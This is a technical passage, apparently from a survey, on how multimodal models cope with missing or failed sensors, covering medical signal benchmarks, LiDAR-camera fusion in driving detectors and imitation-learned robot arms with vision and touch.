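Evidence on mixtures of experts comes from *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nine datasets with more than 390,000 samples in total. None of the datasets involves a robot. They include electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), brain signals during sleep, readings from motion and pulse sensors worn on the body, and hospital records. The models classify recordings, so their output never affects the next reading.

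Zheng and colleagues tested six models in 810 training runs. In one condition, they removed whole streams with a probability of 20% or 50%, always leaving at least one. In the other, they cut gaps into each stream until 20% or 50% of it was missing.

They sorted the models into three families:

- *Channel-independent* models (CLIMB and MIRA) process each channel separately before combining them.
- The *shared-specific* model (ShaSpec) separates the information that streams have in common from the information specific to each.
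- The *mixture-of-experts* models are Flex-MoE, FuseMoE and Maestro.

The metric is AUROC. With two classes, it is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

When whole streams were missing, the mixture-of-experts family lost the most in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and missing rate. The exceptions were both rates on WESAD, a dataset for recognising emotional states from two wrist sensors. The family's disadvantage was less consistent when the streams only had gaps, where it lost the most in 11 of 18 combinations.

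#### A large loss can still leave the best score

Averages over the nine datasets show how each model did when streams disappeared with a probability of 50%.

| Model | Uses sparse experts | Clean AUROC | AUROC with streams missing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShaSpec | No | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| CLIMB | No | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| MIRA | Yes | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Flex-MoE | Yes | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
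| Maestro | Yes | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| FuseMoE | Yes | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

MIRA is in the channel-independent family, but MuteBench also lists it as a model with sparse experts. Grouping it with the other sparse-expert models doesn't weaken the pattern, because all four lose more on average than the two models without sparse experts. FuseMoE accounts for much of the other three's large average loss, although Flex-MoE and Maestro also lose more than MIRA and the two models without sparse experts.

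A model that loses more can still score higher. Maestro has the second-largest loss but the highest average score with streams missing. On five of the nine datasets, a mixture-of-experts model has the best score at this missing rate. On CirCor, which consists of heart sounds and basic patient data, ShaSpec lost 0.001 and Maestro lost 0.041, but Maestro scored 0.755 and ShaSpec 0.677.

Some of the small losses are also signs of a weak model. On the Challenge-2012 dataset of hospital records, ShaSpec scored only 0.610 with nothing missing and rose to 0.645 at the 20% missing rate. Zheng and colleagues report that several runs on this dataset collapsed. FuseMoE scored 0.583 on clean WESAD data, not far above guessing, and improved slightly when streams disappeared. Its low starting score helps explain why mixtures of experts seemed so robust on WESAD.

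WESAD's missing rate is also effectively lower than it sounds, because there are only two channels. If each channel disappears with a probability of 50% but one always stays, a sample keeps both channels a quarter of the time and one channel otherwise, so on average only 37.5% of the channels are missing. With dozens of channels, the same rule would remove almost exactly half.

#### The control for model size

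The six models range from about 1 million to more than 800 million parameters. To reduce this difference, Zheng and colleagues retrained one model from each family at 7.5 to 12.5 million parameters on WESAD and on PTB-XL, a set of 12-lead electrocardiograms.

| Model | WESAD, clean | WESAD, streams missing | PTB-XL, clean | PTB-XL, streams missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShaSpec | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
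| CLIMB | 0.707 | 0.644 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.676 | 0.682 | 0.763 | 0.711 |

Zheng and colleagues compare models by their scores under faults, averaged over missing streams and gaps. ShaSpec scores highest at 0.80, followed by CLIMB at 0.74 and Flex-MoE at 0.70. But ShaSpec was also the most accurate model before the faults. Flex-MoE lost the least on average, dropping 0.020, compared with 0.039 for ShaSpec and 0.046 for CLIMB.

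The control therefore supports ShaSpec as the best choice for these two datasets, but doesn't confirm that mixtures of experts lose the most. In the control, Flex-MoE lost the most of the three models on PTB-XL but nothing on WESAD. In the main benchmark, it also lost the most of the three on PTB-XL and the least on WESAD, where its score fell by 0.009. ShaSpec's results on WESAD changed a lot when it was retrained at a different size for the control. Its score on clean data rose from 0.674 in the main benchmark to 0.783, but its loss when streams were missing grew from 0.023 to 0.067.

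#### Missing data in training

In the main benchmark, the same kinds of missing data appeared in training, validation and testing, and masks marked what was missing. Most of MuteBench therefore measures how well a design learns to work with incomplete data when the gaps are marked. A robot that trained with every sensor working and then loses one faces a different problem.

A smaller experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to that problem. They trained three models on PTB-XL, froze all but a final linear layer, and fitted that layer to complete electrocardiograms from another dataset, Chapman-Shaoxing. They removed data only during testing.

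| Model | Loss with missing data in training | Loss with missing data only in testing |
|---|---|---|
| ShaSpec | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| CLIMB | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.046 | 0.071 |

Both columns show results on Chapman-Shaoxing with streams missing at the 50% rate. The order of the models stays the same, and the mixture of experts again loses the most. But all three lose between 1.5 and 2.4 times as much when they haven't been trained for missing data. Part of that increase may come from transferring a frozen network to another dataset, rather than from the lack of such training.

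#### Filling in the missing signal

Zheng and colleagues also tried to repair the PTB-XL data before classification. They trained a diffusion model, a network that generates data by gradually removing noise, to reconstruct missing parts of a lead from the rest of the same lead. When the gaps were inside leads, this raised the average score of all three models. Flex-MoE gained the most, 0.038 at the 50% rate, while ShaSpec gained 0.001.

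When whole leads were missing, the same repair lowered every average score, by 0.006 to 0.028. The diffusion model processed each lead separately, so it had no real signal for an absent lead and invented one. The invented lead was probably less useful to the classifiers than zeros, even though they trained on the repaired data. Zeros show which leads are missing, but an invented lead can look real, so the repair may have made the fault harder for the classifiers to detect. Reconstructing the missing lead from the other 11 might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

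### How much does the design explain?

The design of the fusion step explains part of the losses, but seems to matter less than the combination of task, training and dominant modality. After accounting for the dataset and the kind of missing data, Zheng and colleagues found that adding model family to parameter count explained another 7% of the variation in robustness. Adding parameter count to model family explained another 3.2%, but this contribution disappeared when they left out FuseMoE, the largest model. The 657 observations came from only six models, and ShaSpec was the only one in the shared-specific family, so any advantage of that family can't be separated from whatever else is unusual about ShaSpec. Each model also kept its own input processing and training code.

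MuteBench reports two rank correlations for the effect of model size, both of which can be reproduced from the averages of the six models. Parameter count has a correlation of −0.03 with the change in score when data is missing, and −0.60 with the score that remains. Larger models thus tended to score lower with data missing, but did not consistently lose more. With six models, even a correlation of −0.60 could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.2).

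A fusion method's robustness can also vary widely between nearly identical tasks. In MultiBench's hospital data, models predict diagnoses from hourly measurements and basic patient information. Liang and colleagues found that low-rank fusion was the most robust model for predicting one group of diagnoses and the least robust for another, even though the patients and inputs were the same. On clean data, it was about as accurate as concatenation on both tasks.

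Concatenation isn't reliably robust either. When models classified phone app screens from a screenshot and a list of the screen's elements, concatenation stayed stable under heavy image noise, which suggests that the model had learned to use the list instead. When predicting stock prices, concatenation was not very robust and did worse than the best model with a single input. Still, across all of MultiBench's datasets, very few methods beat concatenation on both performance under noise and how little performance they lost, so it is a sensible starting point for an engineer.

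The amount of overlap between streams also limits how much performance any design can preserve. The 12 leads of an electrocardiogram record the same heart, so the remaining leads can often replace a lost one. On PTB-XL, the six models in MuteBench lost between 0.017 and 0.075 at the 50% rate. MIMIC-IV combines streams that carry more distinct information, including images, text and electrocardiograms from intensive care. The smallest loss there was 0.041, and four of the other five models lost between 0.06 and 0.075.

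MuteBench removes streams at random and reports average losses, so it can't show whether a model depended mainly on one of them. MultiBench's tests on videos of people speaking do show this. The fused models were more robust to noise in the video and sound than models trained on either one alone. But when the noise affected the words, the most informative input, several fused models were less robust than a words-only model, even though they still had clean video and sound. Liang and colleagues suggest that joint training had made these models overfit to the words.

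## Why do driving detectors suffer more from losing LiDAR than from losing cameras?

LiDAR is usually the most informative input in a self-driving car, as words are in MultiBench's videos. Many detectors that combine LiDAR with cameras find nothing without the LiDAR points, yet keep most of their accuracy with every camera off. This is partly because LiDAR measures distance and cameras do not, and partly because of how engineers design and train the detectors.

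### What each sensor supplies

Driving detectors perform 3D object detection, which means that for each nearby object, such as a car, pedestrian or traffic cone, they output a class, a confidence and a box with a position, size and heading. Most tests in this area use nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore with ten object classes. The recording cars carried one LiDAR and six cameras that together covered 360 degrees.

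LiDAR measures distance directly, but returns few points from small, distant or dark objects. A camera records colour and texture in detail, but each pixel gives only a direction, so a network has to infer distance from clues such as apparent size. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the network assumes that a car is 1.5 m tall when it is actually 1.6 m tall. At 30 m, the car spans about 53.3 pixels vertically, so the network estimates its distance as 1,000 × 1.5 / 53.3 = 28.1 m, which is 1.9 m too short. At 10 m, the same assumption causes an error of only 0.6 m.

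The usual score is *mean average precision* (mAP). For each class, the tester sorts the detections by confidence and works down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean over the classes. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the nuScenes rule, under which a detection is correct if it lies within a set distance of the real object, seen from above. The score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, so the camera estimate that is 1.9 m off counts as correct only at the 2 m and 4 m limits.

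### When LiDAR decides which pixels matter

Many earlier fusion designs used LiDAR to choose which parts of the image to read. *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions. In one, the detector projects each LiDAR point into the image and attaches the image features at that pixel to the point. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, for example, a point 20 m ahead and 2 m to the right lands 100 pixels right of the image's centre. In the other, the detector first finds candidate objects in the LiDAR data and then reads the image features at their positions.

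Without LiDAR points, neither version has any positions to read. Even if the image shows a car clearly, no image features reach the part of the network that outputs boxes. Better weights can't fix this, because the connection depends on LiDAR.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) measured the consequences by simulating faults in recorded data. It tested three fusion models of this kind, along with CenterPoint, which uses LiDAR alone. These are the mAP scores on nuScenes, in percent:

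| Model | Clean | LiDAR covers only 120° | No LiDAR points | Objects lose all their points with 50% probability | Only the front camera works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 56.8 | 15.6 | 0 | 28.4 | no cameras |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 13.3 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 17.6 | 0 | 34.0 | 17.5 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 20.3 | 0 | 34.6 | 64.4 |

When about half of the objects lost their points, the fusion models kept between 45% and 56% of their mAP, and CenterPoint kept 50%. A detector that can't find objects without LiDAR points should lose about half its score in this test. The cameras therefore seem to have contributed very little to finding these objects, although the images still showed them. One score is uncertain because Liang, Xie and colleagues attribute the 34.6 to a LiDAR-only version of TransFusion and report 38.1 for the fused version.

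The camera test in the table is milder than total LiDAR loss because one camera still works. For a fairer comparison, the benchmark also froze each sensor's data for half of the frames. TransFusion's mAP fell to 33.4 with frozen LiDAR but only to 65.9 with frozen cameras. The corresponding scores were 25.3 and 42.1 for PointAugmenting, and 35.2 and 48.3 for MVX-Net. All three models therefore lost more accuracy from frozen LiDAR than from equally frequent camera freezes.

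A model may also resist camera faults because it gets little from its cameras. The benchmark suggests this explanation for TransFusion because adding cameras raised its nuScenes detection score by only 1.5 points. That score combines mAP with errors in box size, heading and speed. MVX-Net, which used its cameras more, lost 71% of its mAP when only the front camera worked.

Training MVX-Net on simulated faults raised its average mAP under camera faults from 44.3 to 49.1, but lowered it under LiDAR faults from 26.4 to 24.6. This fits the model's design, because MVX-Net uses image data only where LiDAR points project onto the image, and training can't supply missing points.

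The benchmark proposes as a minimum standard that a fusion model that loses one sensor should do no worse than a model that uses only the other. All three models failed this standard. Without LiDAR, the fusion models scored 0, while DETR3D, a camera-only detector, scored 34.9 on the same data.

### BEVFusion's separate branches

Liang, Xie and colleagues designed BEVFusion so that its camera branch needs no LiDAR. The network estimates how likely each image feature is to lie at each of several distances, then spreads the feature along its line of sight in those proportions to build a map of the road seen from above. For example, if the probabilities are 0.1 at 28 m, 0.7 at 30 m and 0.2 at 32 m, the cell at 30 m receives 70% of the feature. A separate branch turns the LiDAR points into a map on the same grid. The network then stacks the two maps, mixes them with a convolution and adjusts the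 strength of each feature channel before a shared final stage outputs the bounding boxes.

With LiDAR covering only 120° and training that included such narrowed views, this design reached 41.5 mAP. TransFusion's own way of adding cameras reached 21.0. A test in which objects lost their LiDAR points separates the effect of the design from the effect of the training:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Training that includes missing object points |
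|---|---|---|
| TransFusion, fused | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| BEVFusion with TransFusion's LiDAR branch | 40.8 | 50.3 |

The separate camera branch raised mAP by only 2.7 points under ordinary training, but by 13.1 points when training included the fault. TransFusion gained nothing from training with the fault. The separate branch made it possible to fall back on the camera, but the network still had to learn to do so.

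These experiments always left some LiDAR data in place. When Park and colleagues removed every LiDAR point, BEVFusion scored 0.0, although its camera branch had scored 22.7 when Liang, Xie and colleagues trained it alone. Another team's detector, developed at the same time and also called BEVFusion, scored 0.2. In both, camera features still reached the shared layers, but those layers depended on LiDAR because ordinary training had always paired camera features with LiDAR features.

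### Joining only finished predictions

If the trouble starts where the branches join, one solution is late fusion, which combines only their finished predictions. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compared late fusion with deep fusion, which is another name for mid fusion, and weak fusion, which uses one sensor's output to guide the processing of the other's data. The study tested seven systems for detecting objects, tracking them and completing depth maps, and two of the seven used late fusion.

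The tested systems, including those with late fusion, were not robust enough to corrupted signals. Deep fusion was more robust in some cases, but tightly coupled systems performed worse when they lost a signal. Late and weak fusion were easier to repair. Late fusion is probably easier to repair because an engineer can replace one detector or change the combination rule without retraining everything else.

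Late fusion can still fail when LiDAR is lost if the camera network's predictions are incomplete. For example, if the camera network predicts only 2D boxes in the image and the LiDAR network supplies all the 3D boxes, the system can no longer estimate an object's distance.

Even complete predictions are hard to combine if their confidences aren't comparable. Park and colleagues tried a detector with three separate decoders, one for LiDAR, one for cameras and one for both, and kept the most confident output. On clean data, this lowered mAP from 70.3 to 33.4, because a poor prediction from one decoder could have higher confidence than a good one from another. Average retained performance under faults rose from 78% to 113%, but only because it is measured relative to the clean score, which had fallen so far.

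In weak fusion, LiDAR detection can also depend on the camera. In one common form, the system draws a box around an object in the camera image, then searches for that object only among the LiDAR points in the wedge of space that the box selects. Without a working camera, it has no wedges to search, so it should find nothing even with perfect LiDAR data.

### An expert for each object

Park and colleagues' detector, MoME, uses a learned choice instead of one based on confidence. It starts with a fixed set of *object queries*, which are feature vectors each tied to a position in space. A decoder gathers sensor features for each query and predicts either a box or no object. Because the set of queries is fixed, the positions MoME examines don't depend on finding LiDAR points first.

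MoME has three experts, one for LiDAR features, one for camera features and one for both. A router, or gate, chooses one expert for each query. It projects the query's position into the LiDAR map and a camera image, examines small windows around both points and selects the expert with the highest probability. If LiDAR is blocked on the left, the detector can use only the cameras for an object there and both sensors for an object on the right.

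All three experts are first trained on clean data. Their weights are then frozen, and the router is trained on examples, two thirds of which lack either LiDAR or camera data. It is trained to choose the camera expert when LiDAR is missing, the LiDAR expert when the cameras are missing, and the combined expert otherwise.

The table compares MoME with CMT, an earlier single-decoder detector that was also trained with missing sensors. The last three columns show the share of queries that the router sent to each expert.

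| Condition | CMT, mAP | MoME, mAP | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.3 | 71.2 | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| LiDAR off | 38.3 | 42.5 | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| LiDAR covers only 120° | 43.9 | 50.6 | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Points on objects missing | 66.7 | 67.0 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Cameras off | 61.7 | 63.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mud on the lenses | 65.0 | 65.6 | 81% | 15% | 4% |

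MoME improved most over CMT when LiDAR covered only 120°, leaving two thirds of the circle without LiDAR data. The router then sent 62% of the queries to the camera expert. A version that chose experts without the local windows retained less performance on average than the single decoder (74% compared with 78%), while the full version retained 81%. Much of the benefit seems to come from choosing experts by location.

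The high scores with missing points on objects should be treated with some caution. Park and colleagues measured 63.2 for the second BEVFusion in this test, but Zhang and colleagues measured 34.3 for the same design. One possible reason is that one team removed half of each object's points and the other removed all the points from half the objects, which is much harsher.

The router's choices also barely changed with the weather. It sent 99% of queries to the combined expert in simulated fog and 95% in simulated snow, much as it did on clean data. Its training had included only sensors that were completely on or off.

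MoME keeps 60% of its mAP without LiDAR and 89% without cameras, so losing LiDAR still hurts it far more. The difference is smaller in a newer detector. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) combines several frames from each sensor and weights the two sensors separately in every cell of the map. Its training procedure also removes modalities at random, with a probability of 15%. The detector keeps 67.3% of its mAP without LiDAR and 85.2% without cameras, which lowers its clean score of 74.9 to about 50 without LiDAR and 64 without cameras.

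Narayanan and colleagues say they count a nuScenes detection as correct by how much the boxes overlap, but elsewhere they call their scores the official nuScenes metrics, which use distances. Their absolute scores may therefore not be strictly comparable with those in other papers. They also don't report how well the detector works with a sensor missing when it is trained without random sensor removal, so the effect of that training is unknown.

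### A comparison that changes only the fusion step

Complete detectors differ in so many ways that comparing their scores can't show which part of the design matters. Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test, changing only the block that joins the camera and LiDAR maps and keeping the experts, starting weights, training schedule, data and random seed the same. All versions kept TrustGate, a gate that mixes a LiDAR-guided camera map with one that doesn't need LiDAR.

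| How the maps join | Clean | LiDAR off | Cameras off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 67.2 | 28.5 | 56.0 |
| Addition | 66.8 | 27.1 | 57.2 |
| A weight for each feature channel | 67.6 | 29.4 | 59.1 |
| Weights for channels and for locations | 67.9 | 30.6 | 60.4 |
| A gate for every element | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

Zhang and colleagues' element-wise gate did best in all three conditions. It scored 4.3 points higher than concatenation when LiDAR was missing and 7.6 points higher when cameras were missing. But every version lost 35 to 40 points without LiDAR and 4 to 12 without cameras, so changing the fusion step alone had little effect on the asymmetry. Each version was trained only once, so small differences, such as 0.4 points on clean data, could be due to chance.

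TrustGate mattered more when LiDAR was off. Without it, the detector with the element-by-element gate scored 15.5, compared with 32.8 for the full version. To test the choice of mixture, Zhang and colleagues took the finished detector and replaced TrustGate's output with other values. These are the results without LiDAR:

| How the detector mixes the two camera maps | mAP |
|---|---|
| Only the LiDAR-guided map | 0.0 |
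| Equal parts of both | 24.1 |
| A formula based on the density of LiDAR points | 29.4 |
| Only the map that needs no LiDAR | 31.6 |
| TrustGate | 32.8 |

The comparison favours TrustGate because the rest of the detector was trained with its outputs, not the alternatives. Even so, simply using the map that needs no LiDAR scored within 1.2 points of TrustGate.

TrustGate gave the LiDAR-guided map an average weight of 0.81 on clean data and about 0.49 with LiDAR off. An empty LiDAR input should produce the same weight in every frame, so with LiDAR off TrustGate should score about the same as an equal mix of the two maps. Its reported score is 8.7 points higher, and the average weight can't explain the difference.

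Zhang and colleagues also tested a camera-only detector, which scored 32.6, so their full model without LiDAR just meets the standard that the 2022 benchmark proposed. But if LiDAR fails completely, the absence of all points is easy to notice, and a car could get almost the same result by switching to the camera-only detector. The fused design is more useful when some LiDAR data remain. With LiDAR covering only 120°, it scored 41.1, while the original BEVFusion scored 20.2 and the camera-only detector would still score 32.6.

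### Training can nearly remove the asymmetry

Zhang and colleagues also varied how often each sensor was missing in training, without changing the design. Both sensors were present in half of the examples in every version.

| LiDAR missing in training | Cameras missing in training | Clean | LiDAR off | Cameras off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
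| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| 40% | 10% | 68.1 | 31.5 | 53.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

The detector in the first row had a camera branch that needed no LiDAR, but it almost failed when LiDAR was off because it had never been trained without LiDAR. The detector in the last row had never been trained without cameras, and losing them was nearly as damaging as losing LiDAR. The scores with clean sensor data differ by less than one point, so ordinary testing would not reveal how differently these detectors behave when a sensor is missing.

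The order of training also had a large effect. The full method starts from a trained camera-only detector. When the camera branch started from scratch instead, the score on clean data fell only from 68.3 to 64.2, but the score without LiDAR fell from 32.8 to 17.6. This fits the theory that a network makes less use of the input it learns from more slowly. The version with everything trained together scored 4.8 without LiDAR, but it also scored only 41.6 on clean data, so it was probably undertrained in general.

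### How much of the gap is physics?

For BEVFusion, we can roughly estimate how much of the drop in accuracy comes from lost information and how much from the fused network's failure to use what remains. The estimate combines the clean and single-branch scores of Liang, Xie and colleagues with the fault tests of Park and colleagues, and uses the single-branch networks as unimodal baselines.

| | LiDAR lost | Cameras lost |
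|---|---|---|
| Fused network with both sensors | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Network trained on the remaining sensor alone | 22.7 | 64.9 |
| Fused network after the loss | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Loss from having only the remaining sensor | 45.2 | 3.0 |
| Further loss in the fused network | 22.7 | 8.7 |

Losing LiDAR lowers the detection score by 56.2 points more than losing the cameras does. Of that gap, 42.2 points come from the difference between the LiDAR-only and camera-only networks, and 14.0 come from the further loss when the fused network does worse than a network trained on the remaining sensor alone. About three quarters of the gap would therefore remain even if the fused network always did as well as that single-sensor network.

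But cameras can support a higher score than the camera network's 22.7. The camera-only detector of Zhang and colleagues reaches 32.6 on the same recordings, and MambaFusion still scores about 50 without LiDAR. Some of MambaFusion's advantage probably comes from using eight frames, because movement between frames gives clues about distance. Losing LiDAR lowers the score more than losing cameras does, by 56 points for BEVFusion, 31 for the detector of Zhang and colleagues, 21 for MoME and 13 for MambaFusion. All four use the same sensors and recorded scenes, so physics can't explain why the gap varies so much.

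Some gap is likely to remain for physical reasons. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the gap they found to LiDAR's precise geometry, which images can't fully replace. MambaFusion also scored lower with Gaussian noise in the LiDAR data (62.5) than in the images (74.6), although the two noise levels weren't calibrated to be equally severe.

Which sensor is the better backup also depends on the conditions. In the harshest night simulation that Zhang and colleagues used, the camera-only DETR3D fell to 2.0 mAP, while the original BEVFusion, with LiDAR unaffected, still scored 62.1. In the harshest snow, which corrupted both sensors, the original scored 0.5 and the improved version 2.5. The improved version shares information between sensors better, but that helps little when neither sensor provides useful information.

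### Detection scores are not driving results

All these figures come from recorded frames, not closed-loop tests. mAP also doesn't weight objects by how much they matter to the driver, so missing a pedestrian 5 m ahead of the car lowers it about as much as missing one 40 m behind. A box that is 3 m too far away still counts as correct at the 4 m limit, although that error could matter a great deal when braking.

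The tests don't measure how often the faults happen either. According to the 2022 benchmark paper, its faults rarely occur in real driving. The benchmark applies them to a whole dataset to test the models under extreme conditions, so its results can't be converted into a failure rate per kilometre.

Narayanan and colleagues say that their detector preserves "essential safety margins" after losing a sensor. Keeping 67.3% of mAP doesn't establish that, because the figure doesn't show whether the lost third consists of distant parked cars or of pedestrians in the car's path, or whether a planner using the remaining detections would stop in time. Finding out would take a closed-loop test in which the car has to drive on, or pull over, after its LiDAR fails.

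## What happens when a robot arm loses useful sensing in the middle of a task?

A brief sensor fault can ruin a robot arm's task even if the sensor recovers, because by then the arm may be in a position that its training didn't cover. Many policies for robot arms learn by imitation. A person performs the task many times, often by remote control, and the network learns to predict the person's next action from the sensor readings. It therefore learns mostly about situations that a competent person encounters. A wrong action takes the robot somewhere less familiar, where another wrong action is more likely, a problem researchers call *compounding error*.

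### How mistakes multiply

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. The policy's expected total cost is then at most

expert's cost + T²ε

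The bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* grows with the square of the number of steps because one early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. If the chance of a first mistake at each step, ε, is 0.001 and every step after that mistake also goes wrong, the policy makes an average of 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200. If mistakes didn't compound, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

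A robot that can recover from mistakes does much better. If one wrong action never adds more than u to the remaining cost, the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. With u = 5 and the same ε, that is at most 0.5 over 100 steps. To lower this error rate, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a training method in which the policy acts, an expert gives the right action for every situation it reached, and the policy is retrained on all the data so far.

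A robot arm's actions vary continuously, so its errors are usually small deviations rather than clear mistakes. Suppose a policy adds an error of 0.1 mm at every step. If its corrections shrink the existing deviation by 10% per step, the total deviation stays below 1 mm, but if they enlarge it by 10% per step, the total reaches 116 mm after 50 steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the errors of smooth, deterministic policies trained only on demonstrations can grow exponentially, even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. This holds for any training algorithm. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control at all eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies. Committing to several actions at a time, generating actions by diffusion, and training on demonstrations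 that cover a wider range of situations can all reduce the problem.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examined how many planned actions a robot should carry out before it plans again. Compounding errors only partly explained the results, and they played a large role only with the smallest training set, which had 100 demonstrations.

### When and how the sensor fails

A sensor fault raises the error rate while it lasts. If a camera fault raises the chance of a mistake to 10% per step for 15 steps, the robot has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of making at least one mistake. When the fault ends, the image is clean again, but it may show a dropped object or a gripper on the wrong side of a handle.

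The kind of fault also affects how the robot fails. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language-action (VLA) models, π0.5 and GR00T, which turn images and written instructions into robot movements. Black images and frozen images led to similarly low success rates but different physical failures. Freezing caused more extreme joint movements, perhaps because a frozen image never shows that a correction has worked, so the model keeps making it. Blackouts after the gripper closed could cause more dropped objects, especially when the model had no readings of the robot's joints.

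In some runs on a real robot, the arm completed the task despite a camera fault but made unintended contact with surrounding objects. Success rates can therefore understate the harm a fault does. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a simulated benchmark, lets testers study the effect of timing more systematically by hiding the target object, the area where the gripper makes contact or a whole camera view during chosen phases of a task.

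### A separate policy for each sense

Touch is a useful test of mid-task sensing because it often matters only after the camera has lost sight of the object. Chen and colleagues built Policy Consensus to keep vision from masking such a brief signal. It consists of diffusion policies, which are networks trained to predict the noise that researchers have added to demonstrated actions. To act, the network starts from random numbers and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a usable movement remains.

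With a camera and touch pads, Policy Consensus works like this:

1. An encoder turns each modality's reading into features, and the policy adds information about the robot's own state, such as its joint angles.
2. For each modality, two diffusion models predict the noise in the current candidate action. They use only that modality's features and the robot's state.
3. The policy averages the two predictions for each modality.
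4. A gate gives each modality a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
5. The policy adds up the weighted predictions, removes some of the noise, and repeats the process on the slightly cleaner action.

If nᵥ and nₜ are the noise predictions from vision and touch, the combined prediction is

n = wᵥnᵥ + wₜnₜ

Adding noise predictions in this way approximately multiplies the probabilities that the separate policies give to each action a:

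p(a) ∝ pᵥ(a)^wᵥ × pₜ(a)^wₜ

An action is therefore likely only if it is reasonably likely under both policies. Suppose the gripper is inside a bag and the touch policy proposes moving 10 mm to the left, with a standard deviation of 5 mm. The camera can't see the object, so the vision policy's proposals are centred on no movement, with a standard deviation of 20 mm. With equal weights, the most likely combined movement is 9.4 mm to the left, because the vision proposals are too spread out to have much influence. If the vision policy's standard deviation were also 5 mm, despite the blocked view, the most likely combined movement would be only 5 mm. As with multiplied class probabilities in late fusion, a failed sensor does much more harm when the predictions based on it are concentrated around a wrong value than when they are spread out.

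Training each policy separately also removes one cause of dominance. In joint training, vision can reduce the shared error so much that little is left to train the part of the model that uses touch. Separate training prevents this because each policy is trained on its own error.

#### Results on a real arm

Chen and colleagues tested the method on an arm with two side-view cameras and a pad of 12 by 32 pressure sensors on each finger. The arm had to pick up a marker hidden from the cameras (80 training demonstrations), turn a spoon within the gripper (60), and insert two puzzle pieces, a goat and a cow (50).

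| Task | Vision alone | Vision and touch, features concatenated | Policy Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marker | 35% | 5% | 65% |
| Spoon | 67% | 21% | 75% |
| Puzzle, goat | 25% | 35% | 58% |
| Puzzle, cow | 30% | 45% | 45% |

On the first two tasks, adding touch by concatenation gave much worse results than using vision alone. Chen and colleagues don't state how many trials they ran. If they ran 20 per method on the marker task, vision alone would have succeeded 7 times, concatenation once and Policy Consensus 13 times. The drop from 7 to 1 would be barely significant under Fisher's exact test (p = 0.04), and the rise from 7 to 13 would not be significant (p = 0.11). The evidence that Policy Consensus beats concatenation on this task is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats vision alone.

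### Why did adding touch make the policy worse?

In Bushman (2026), *New computational approach enhances multi-modal manipulation*, Haonan Chen says the failure happens because touch rarely matters, so ordinary training treats it as noise.

This explains why a policy might gain nothing from touch, but not why its success rate fell from 35% to 5%. A network that ignored the touch pads should do about as well as one using vision alone, so the extra input must have done some harm. In the spoon task, the concatenated policy failed at the initial grasp, which the vision-only policy could usually handle. The vision-only policy typically failed later, when placing the spoon precisely. With so few demonstrations, the network may have learned accidental patterns in the touch data, and an early error could then have led to touch readings unlike any in training.

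Concatenation doesn't always cause this problem. It beat vision alone on both puzzle pieces, and other studies also found gains from adding touch. In *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion policy and a touch sensor that films how a soft gel deforms. They ran 30 trials per task for each policy.

| Task | Vision alone | Touch added by concatenation | Touch added by cross-attention |
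|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a test tube and insert it | 14 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Wipe a board | 18 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Insert a peg | 20 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Total | 52 of 90 | 71 of 90 | 77 of 90 |

Cross-attention lets the wrist-camera features and the touch features influence each other before the network combines them with the rest. It did slightly better than concatenation on every task, but the 95% intervals for the totals overlap. The kind of touch signal that helped also depended on the phase. Policies given the shape of the contact often gripped well but failed when they had to turn the tube or keep wiping. Those given the gel's sideways stretching had more trouble with the first grip but less trouble controlling the contact afterwards.

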